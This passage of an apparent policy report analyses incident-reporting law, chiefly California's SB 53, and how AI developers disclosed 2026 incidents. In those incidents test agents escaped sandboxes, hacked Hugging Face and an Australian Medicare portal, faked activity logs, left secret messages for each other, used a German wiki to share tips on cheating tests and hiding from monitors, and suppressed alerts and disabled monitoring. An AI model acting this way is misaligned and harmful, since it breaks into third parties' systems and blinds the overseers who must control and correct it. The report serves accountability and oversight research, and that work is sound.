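All four rules cover risks that nobody has measured poorly. A chemical company must report a substantial risk before anyone is hurt, but an AI developer mostly doesn't have to report one until harm has occurred.

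### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local).

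On the public facts, Snow was right about three of the four categories. The attackers used stolen credentials to get into a database, but nobody has reported a death or injury. The first category, on model weights, and the third, on loss of control, both require one, so neither applies, even though OpenAI plainly lost control of its models.

The second category comes closer to applying. An unsupervised cyberattack by models that had evaded control fits the conduct described in the definition of catastrophic risk, but there is no sign of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. On an ordinary reading, a risk of killing 50 people hasn't materialised if nobody has died. A lawyer might argue, though, that the risk materialises as soon as the model does the dangerous thing, so that any harm afterwards counts.

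The bill's history also supports the state. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by limiting some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. A press release from Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote the bill, gave "major cyber-attacks" and "loss of model control" as examples of what developers must report. Anyone who relied on the press release would have expected the Hugging Face attack to be reportable.

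The fourth category, deception, doesn't require any harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated part of the incident and found, according to Mission Local, that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is certainly a deceptive technique, and it makes monitoring harder. But the law also seems to require that the model deceived the developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to pass a test, and a model's purpose is hard to prove.

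The exclusion for evaluations probably doesn't settle the matter. It applies only to the deception category, and only if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. OpenAI's evaluation measured how well the models could hack. By KQED's account, the models were told to hack but not to leave the test environment or attack another company, and a test of hacking isn't obviously a test of whether a model will falsify its logs.

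To be reportable, the deception must also demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The act gives no baseline for the increase and no measure of what is material. Suppose that after the incident a developer raises its estimate of the chance of a billion-dollar attack by its models from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The estimate is ten times higher, but the developer might still call a rise of 0.09 percentage points immaterial. A developer with no estimate can say that the incident does not demonstrate an increase. SB 53 has no equivalent of EPA's allowance for severe harms.

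Snow also gave his opinion before METR published its findings in late August, so he may not have known about the faked logs. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident fell outside the deception category, so the state's conclusion is convincing about harm but less so about deception.

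Under the EU code, OpenAI would probably have had five days to report the attack, because the code expressly includes cyberattacks. The five days would have started when OpenAI connected the attack to its own models. According to KQED, this was days after Hugging Face stopped the intrusion.

A threshold this high also makes a lack of reports hard to interpret. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If no incident reaches the threshold, the office receives no reports, whether or not developers are complying.

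### Attempts to widen the law

Wiener's public position shifted over the summer. In July he told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong but saw the work as unfinished. In September he told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. His claim is plausible, because SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The requirement would have applied even if nobody had been hurt, though a developer could have disputed that the risk had increased.

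OpenAI, which had opposed both bills, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to cover frontier models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI's definition of such an incident includes conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

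SB 53 already applies to models before release. It covers developers that have only started training a model, and incident reports must state whether internal use was involved. So the larger changes in OpenAI's proposal would be the duty to monitor and the word "could", which would make incidents reportable even if they caused no harm. The proposal is also narrow, because it covers only incidents that affect a third party. It would clearly cover the Hugging Face incident, but perhaps not another OpenAI incident that KQED mentions, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also would not cover a model that took over OpenAI's own network without touching anyone else's.

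In September, California's Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, announced on 18 November, include wider incident reporting and a power for the state to shut down dangerous models in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would also cut the time for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

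If the state was right that nothing about the Hugging Face attack had to be reported, the shorter deadline would have made no difference in that case, though a lower reporting threshold would have. A lower threshold would also cover incidents that a developer had understood for only a day or two. Reports on those incidents would have to be brief and open to correction, which the existing form already allows.

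None of this is law yet. OpenAI made its request public on 21 August, and the legislative session ended ten days later, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January. A campaign called AI Special Session wants Newsom to recall legislators before then. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to treat it as urgent.

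Newsom's office has defended SB 53 as a law designed to be updated. The law requires an annual review, and the California Department of Technology invites the public to contribute to it on its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The review covers only the definitions of a frontier model and of the two kinds of developer, not the disputed definition of a critical safety incident.

In Australia, mandatory incident reporting by AI developers remains a proposal. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws.

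*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. AI changes so fast that lawmakers risk either locking in bad rules or acting too late, so the study recommends that companies disclose what they know and governments check it. It also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. How the state triages that information is, according to the study, among the early choices that will shape how it manages AI risks for years. One of the study's writers, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Another has moved to Anthropic, and an adviser on the study has moved to OpenAI.

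If the purpose of reporting is to gather evidence, SB 53's threshold is too high. An attack that injures nobody can reveal as much about a model as one that injures someone, and the state can learn from it before anyone is hurt. A lower threshold would also bring in many trivial reports, which is why the study's point about triage matters. An office that receives a hundred reports of minor escapes needs someone who can recognise a serious one among them.

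## How AI developers disclosed the incidents of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed incidents involving their AI systems in 2026. Several came to light after July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old records for similar cases. The best-documented incident is OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website, because a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it.

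### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It publishes totals, such as spending on a type of medicine, on a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Officials say the site is separate from the systems that handle individual claims, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

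In June, OpenAI was training and testing a model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble finding the figure and got into parts of a website that were not public. In a statement reproduced at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

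The table is based on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on the emails and messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled on 23 November. The last row comes from A News. Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | What happened | Days since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | An OpenAI agent got into the portal | |
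| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 29 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's cybersecurity staff found the email | 1 |
| 14 September | They began to check whether the flaw was real | 3 |
| 15 September | They confirmed it | 1 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and central cybersecurity officials heard | 4 |
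| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public | 5 |

Some reports date the breach to 18 June, which was still the date in California.

The public heard about the Medicare breach 97 days after it happened, but as far as the documents show, nobody at OpenAI noticed it for the first 54. OpenAI found it in a review of what it called "billions" of training and evaluation runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. It had no particular reason to search until 20 July, a month after the Medicare breach, when it traced that attack to its own agents. It then took about three weeks to find the breach, which seems fairly quick for a search of that size. The more serious failure in this period was that no alarm went off in June.

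The next 29 days are harder to excuse. The security team knew about the incident by 12 August at the latest, because they had written it down by then. OpenAI's public account gives the date only as "mid-August". The documents don't show when the team first saw the evidence, so 29 days is a minimum.

### The email of 10 September

OpenAI sent its email in the middle of the night in Canberra, which was Wednesday morning in California. It used an address that Services Australia provides for the public to report security flaws. OpenAI's security team wrote about a "security vulnerability", but explained that an OpenAI model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The team also offered to brief the agency and supply evidence. A careful reader would have realised that an AI system had already got into the server.

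Nobody read the email on the day it arrived. Staff check the inbox only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. A daily check should have found the email within 24 hours, but staff took almost 36, so somebody probably missed it on the Thursday. The following Monday, the agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives what he called an initial heads-up about a potential vulnerability. Staff were already working to secure the site by then.

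The agency confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, but the news took four more days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. A cybersecurity team naturally treats a tip about a website flaw as a repair job. Other people, who worked elsewhere, would have seen a foreign company's AI breaking into a government system as a matter for the prime minister.

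Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay and about the way OpenAI had notified the government, calling the latter "unacceptable". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had notified the organisations and was giving them technical information.

OpenAI's wait before reporting the breach caused more of the delay than its choice of address. Central officials heard 38 days after OpenAI had documented the breach, and only the last nine of those days came after it emailed the agency on 10 September. If OpenAI had sent the same email to the same inbox on 12 August, and the agency had been just as slow, central officials would have heard on about 21 August. A telephone call to the right office on 10 September would have reached them only nine days sooner than the email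 did.

During those 29 days, OpenAI knew of a hole in a government website that let a visitor run commands on the server, and it had not told the website's owner. OpenAI's model had found the hole while looking for a statistic about skin medicines, so somebody with worse intentions could presumably have found it too. There is no public evidence that anyone did, but the risk was a practical reason to write to the owner at once, even if OpenAI still wanted to learn more about its model's behaviour.

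The government also wanted some time before it announced the breach, as OpenAI had before telling the government. In its emails and messages, staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Albanese announced it five days after the central offices heard about it. That is not long, because the government also had to find out what the agent had taken, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity and electronic intelligence agency.

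### Kwon's explanation

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September. On 6 October Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, appeared in Sydney before a parliamentary committee on AI. Altman had declined to attend, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had not written sooner because it "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected. Information Age also reports that he conceded the response was not good enough and that OpenAI should have informed them much sooner. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", and that it should use the right channels to reach several parts of a government.

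His reason was better for some websites than for others. The August review found activity at four Australian organisations, and OpenAI's descriptions of them differ a lot.

| Organisation | What OpenAI says its models did |
|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Used a public crime map to obtain configuration details, job logs and website metadata |
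| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve configuration details and aggregate survey statistics |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded statistics that appear to have been public, and failed to get past access controls |

OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the Victorian information should have been accessible, because that depends on the policies of the agency that holds it. Asking the agency would have been the quickest way to find out. For the Victorian site and the institute, the company could honestly have doubted whether it had a breach to report. It had much less room for doubt about Services Australia. A model that runs commands on a government server without permission has broken in, and OpenAI could have said so without knowing what the model had taken.

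OpenAI's first notice, the email of 10 September, was also inaccurate, even after 29 days of checking. In it, OpenAI's security team wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys). In its statement of 28 September, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have left those credentials in use, though OpenAI may have corrected the point privately before it published the statement.

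OpenAI could have sent the agency a three-sentence notice on 12 August, saying that one of its models had got into the portal on 19 June through a flaw that was probably still open, that it was checking what the model had taken, and that it would write again within a week. The agency could then have fixed the flaw and changed its passwords. OpenAI could have left the other details for the second message, as under NIS2.

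Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed. He was probably right, since the agency had gone 83 days without noticing it. OpenAI therefore reported a breach it might have been able to conceal, which counts in its favour. But Kwon's answer also means that Australia depended on OpenAI to find the breach, judge it correctly and choose to report it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, similarly complained in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* that people were relying on OpenAI's goodwill to learn what was happening.

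Kwon also said that the company had been trying to work out its own standard for voluntary disclosures and should probably have consulted more people about it. OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome compulsory reporting, which the Australian government was considering.

The company says that it now notifies those affected immediately, before it fully understands an incident, and that it monitors models during tests so that unauthorised use of the internet sets off an alarm. According to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*, these changes allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, the week before the hearing. That is much faster than the earlier 29 days if the 48 hours ran from detection, or the earlier 83 days if they ran from the hack itself. But this was only one case, and the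 company knew that week that an Australian committee was about to question it.

### Hugging Face spoke first

According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, between 11 and 13 July its agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face that led to these reviews. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. The New York Times' *How AI model went rogue and attacked a digital library* reports that OpenAI revealed its part on a Tuesday, apparently 21 July.

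OpenAI published about a day after it knew, and eight days after the attack ended. By then Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in, and Hugging Face's own investigation might have led to OpenAI. It is hard to know, except from the Medicare case, how quickly OpenAI would have disclosed an attack that its victim had not noticed.

OpenAI then brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit that works on AI safety. The company and the two groups published their findings on 26 August. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI set the terms of the review, restricted it to roughly the week of the breach, and gave the investigators only a few days in its offices. The review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher,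 said the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups like METR depend on the developers they investigate for continued access. Both criticisms are fair, though outsiders still learn more from a week of records than from a press release.

OpenAI quickly published information about the attack, but it was less forthcoming about other incidents. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to the company after the attack to ask whether it knew of any similar cases, and Ryan says it refused to answer.

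### The German wiki

At least one similar case occurred earlier in the year. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German website about programming, as a message board. Independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits in which agents exchanged tips on cheating in their tests and hiding from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The site's moderators began deleting the pages in June.

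Nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly when the company found out about the incident. The Nightingale researchers noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI had looked at the site, and inferred that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September. It later denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but the denial, at least as Nolan reports it, does not address the claim about executives.

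OpenAI did not say in its statement when it had learned of the incident. It said the wiki case resembled other examples of misalignment (an AI system failing to follow human intentions) that it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for disclosing such cases. This position is partly reasonable, since agents tested on a large scale misbehave constantly and most cases are trivial. But OpenAI did not own the wiki. The wiki's moderators spent time removing thousands of edits made by OpenAI's agents, and no one has reported that the company contacted them.

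OpenAI did report the wiki incident to one overseer, the European Commission, which confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report but refused to say when. If the report arrived before the Reuters story, OpenAI had told the Commission about the incident while declining to answer a question from two US legislators that would have covered it. If it arrived afterwards, the story may have prompted it. OpenAI also promised to publish a framework for reporting misalignment incidents within weeks.

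### When outsiders run the tests

Disclosure was faster in the one dated case where a government body was present. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran evaluations with internet access deliberately switched on. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In some, they invented identities to persuade a volunteer software maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

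The incident was public by 5 August, at most 11 days after the first of these runs. That day Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, linked to OpenAI's account of it. The developers did not have to decide whether to notify the British government, because its own staff were running the tests.

The same OpenAI post described an incident at Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for OpenAI. Irregular had invented a target for an exercise and given it a name that happened to belong to a real website. The exercise should have been cut off from the internet but wasn't, so the model attacked the real site. The excerpt Willison quotes doesn't give the date of the attack or say whether anyone told the site's owner.

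### Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that the company had set up incorrectly, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest break-in was in April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the models in all four incidents had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

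Anthropic published its July disclosure between three and four months after the earliest breach, but probably much sooner after it found out. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack. If that review found the three breaches, Anthropic published within about two weeks of learning of them, since Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. However, Anthropic may have known about one of the breaches earlier.

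Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident 41 days after the first three. It may have found the fourth late in the same review, in which case it was right not to hold back the first three until the review was complete. Or it may have known about the fourth in July and still been checking it. Only the date Anthropic detected the incident would show which explanation is correct.

Orr also told the committee that the review had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. He said Anthropic would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected any. Pearlman took this as a criticism of OpenAI. The promise sets a stricter standard than OpenAI met, but promises about cases that haven't happened are easy to make, and this one covers only incidents that Anthropic detects. Anthropic's own breaches in April show that detection can take months.

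Meta made its own disclosure in August. Google confirmed in September, only after a press report, events that had taken place in May, three to five months earlier. The Straits Times says that Gemini, Google's consumer model, had got into several systems by guessing login details. Google may have taken until September to detect this and then admitted it quickly, or it may have known in May and said nothing all summer.

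### An earlier intrusion at OpenAI

OpenAI had faced a similar decision after a human hacker got into its internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024, citing people who knew about it.

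Executives told employees at a meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government. The newspaper report came about 15 months after the staff meeting.

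OpenAI informed one overseer, its own board, without outside pressure. It also had respectable reasons for not disclosing the intrusion more widely, since companies are often hacked and most don't announce it when no customer data is missing. The weak point is the executives' judgement that the hacker was harmless. A company is poorly equipped to work out whether an anonymous intruder works for a foreign state, and the executives decided that the FBI, which has specialists in this work, didn't need to check.

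### The dates side by side

"Unknown" in the table means that none of these accounts gives a date.

| Incident | Event | Developer aware | Those affected told | Government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal messages | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | OpenAI was the victim | Law enforcement not told | July 2024, by the press |
| OpenAI, German wiki | About two months in 2026 | Unknown; weeks before September, by employees' accounts | Unknown | European Commission, date withheld | September, by the press |
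| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, in the same email; central bodies about 19 September | 24 September, by the prime minister |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew of the attack | Unknown | 16 July, by Hugging Face; OpenAI's part apparently 21 July |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, UK tests | 25–28 July | Unknown | Unknown | A government institute ran the tests | By 5 August |
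| OpenAI, Irregular's test | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 5 August |
| Anthropic, first three | From April | Unknown; probably late July | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 9 September, by Anthropic |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August, by Meta |
| Google | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, after a press report |

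Only the Medicare row has a date in every column, and half of those dates became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked the government for its correspondence. The two columns about notices are the emptiest, followed by the column of awareness dates. Developers have generally been willing to say what their models did and when, but less willing to say when their staff found out.

The table also covers only a small share of the cases. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. If each of those notices had a timeline as full as the Australian one, readers could tell whether 29 days was typical. Services Australia might have waited longer than most because OpenAI misjudged the case, or less time because it was a government agency.

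More incidents may come to light, because OpenAI is still searching about 50 petabytes of records going back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. If it found a breach from that November in October 2026, the breach would have gone undetected for about 11 months without anyone deciding to keep it quiet. How OpenAI's staff act in the days after finding a breach will therefore be a better test of Kwon's promise than how long the breach went undetected.

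## Whether the same causes operate in AI companies

Companies in other industries have often delayed reporting because they wanted more facts first. OpenAI gave the same reason for its delay in reporting the Medicare breach, so this cause operates in at least one AI company. It is more doubtful that the missing facts justified a delay of 29 days.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had just as much to find out about its own runaway agents as OpenAI did, and it published an account within a week. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They shut down the tests within about an hour. AISI warned GitHub, where the agents had been active, and published its account on 4 August, the same day as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic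 models hacking during testing* (2026). It acknowledged that it could not yet tell whether the agents had understood that they were acting in the real world. The comparison slightly favours AISI, because its staff noticed the activity as it happened, whereas OpenAI's staff had to reconstruct a run nearly two months old.

Some of the missing facts would also have taken much longer than a month to find. On 30 July Anthropic blamed its first three break-ins more on the test software and how people had run it than on the models themselves, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Anthropic concluded in September that the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing this. Its explanation changed, but it maintained throughout that Claude had carried out the break-ins, so a developer can report what its model did long before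 it can explain why.

### A small chance of being found out

The economic models predict that an offender that is unlikely to be caught will keep quiet. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered, yet OpenAI reported it, which contradicts the simplest form of this prediction.

But others besides Services Australia could have exposed the breach. Transluce, an independent AI laboratory, used public records from a web-scanning site to find three occasions in May and June when agents had probed data providers for weaknesses. It tied two of them to OpenAI. An employee could also have told a reporter, as happened with the German wiki. If the agency had a 5% chance of finding the breach, outside researchers 10% and a reporter 20%, the chance that at least one of them would find it was 32%.

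A company with many incidents also has to consider them together. If each of 100 incidents has only a 2% chance of becoming public, the chance that at least one does is 87%, and journalists and regulators would then ask about the rest. OpenAI had at least 100 organisations to notify, and may have reported the Medicare breach because it expected someone to discover at least one of the incidents. We can't tell from the evidence whether it reported the breach for that reason or out of a sense of duty.

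OpenAI has allegedly been less open with California. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Johnson (2026) summarises the accusation as stonewalling in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, but no court has tested it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says the company has made an "extensive and transparent effort" and will keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

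If the allegation is true, it fits the economic models quite well. A developer that notifies the owner of a hacked website has to apologise and perhaps face some bad publicity. A full answer to an attorney general can become evidence in a lawsuit, so a company might willingly send the notice but withhold the answer.

### Disclosures that came together

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on about 21 July, and Anthropic, AISI, Meta and Google disclosed or confirmed incidents by the end of September. The timing resembles that of car recalls, which cluster when companies wait for a competitor to go first.

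The rival explanation is that one incident made every company search its records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* takes this view, saying that the Hugging Face breach "sparked a wave of admissions". A company that was waiting for others to disclose first would have known about its incident before July, while a company that found it in a review would have learned of it afterwards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their reviews support the rival explanation, at least for the incidents those reviews found. It is unknown when Meta and Google learned of their incidents, so their motives can't be judged. AISI fits neither explanation, because its tests ran in late July and its own alarm revealed the problem.

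Carmakers benefit from letting a competitor announce a recall first, because the first company to announce one suffers the largest fall in its share price. Pusateri similarly complained that California's lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). But OpenAI had the largest known incident, which is enough reason for a prosecutor to start with OpenAI.

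### Worse events

Nobody can say yet whether AI developers are slower to report their worst incidents. Only two incidents, the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare breach, have usable dates, and the victim of the Hugging Face attack had already announced it.

Even with good dates, researchers could detect only a large effect of severity on delay. Among drug companies, the rates of late reporting for deaths and for other events differed by only 2.4 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, a researcher would need about 2,500 reports of each kind. For a gap between 50% and 20%, about 40 of each would be enough. OpenAI's 80 or more incidents might therefore be just enough to detect a large effect, if half were severe and the company published the date it discovered each one.

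### Staff who spoke up

Some people at AI companies have spoken up about risks, although the experiments on silence suggest that engineers who notice trouble will often tell nobody. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers gave public warnings when they left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies about whether to release their newest models. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases.

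OpenAI employees have also complained to the company's leaders and board about weak protection of its secrets, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Some thought management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. The complaints concerned spies and leaks, not misbehaving agents, but they suggest that warnings can reach OpenAI's leaders without much result.

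The evidence about an actual incident is harder to interpret. A team at OpenAI noticed problematic agent behaviour in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Lemieux and Abouzeid write in one passage that nobody escalated these signals, and in another that the escalation did not produce an adequate response. The discrepancy matters because staff silence would need a different remedy from managers failing to listen. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which erased the message board the agents had been using, but the agents set it up again four days later. OpenAI now requires responders to pause any activity that they can't clear within 30 minutes.

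So it would be inaccurate to describe staff at these companies as generally silent, though some employees' accounts suggest they feel that speaking up changes nothing. Both conclusions rest on people who chose to talk. Those who kept quiet don't appear in news stories, and nobody has interviewed a broad sample of AI company staff as Milliken and her colleagues did with their MBA students.

Speaking up may also have become riskier. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, adds that some of the material allegedly went to an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers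 accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety, ABC News reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thinks the reasons OpenAI first gave were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed between the three. OpenAI later referred to a bigger breach of trust but did not describe it.

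Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of the researchers' former colleagues probably can't either. An employee who doesn't know whether OpenAI punished a leak or a dissenting opinion has reason to be careful about both. SB 53 offers little reassurance, because it doesn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups.

### What is different about AI developers

A carmaker often learns that a car has stalled from the driver, but nobody reported many of the AI incidents, and the developer found them only by searching old logs. This gives the developer unusual control over when it learns of an incident, since it can delay finding out by searching slowly, without withholding anything it knows. OpenAI appears to be searching hard, though, using AI models that run on about 7,000 dedicated processors, according to Information Age.

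The logs may also be unreliable, because an AI system, unlike the boiler company's valve, might be able to interfere with the records of its own faults. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

AI developers also have no settled regulator. OpenAI told an Australian agency about one incident and the European Commission about another. In California, one office receives incident reports and another sued OpenAI. These arrangements may change again, because Anthropic has privately circulated a draft federal bill that would stop US states from requiring incident reports, according to Wiblin. After criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that limits state laws. Uncertainty about which government office to contact excuses some delay, but not a failure to tell a website's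 owner that a model has broken into the site.

Outside testers often know about an incident too. In the leniency experiments, participants reported promptly because they feared their partners would report first, and an outside tester could put similar pressure on a developer. But the tester could also have its own reasons to keep quiet. One of Anthropic's partners built the environments for all four of the company's incidents, and a misconfiguration left those environments open to the internet, so disclosure would have embarrassed the partner too.

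On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI may ask for confidential details to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Even so, Apollo has six people in the building for four months, which gives executives less reason to expect that a secret will last.

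AI developers are also used to publishing research on how their models fail. OpenAI has described models that left themselves instructions to conceal mistakes, and Anthropic has described an agent that deleted other jobs on the company's systems. This probably makes their staff less embarrassed than a carmaker's engineers about admitting failures. But researchers usually publish when they have finished a study, and they can do so without naming or notifying anyone. The examples of misalignment that OpenAI had already published did not help the volunteers cleaning up the German wiki.

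### Disclosure as advertising

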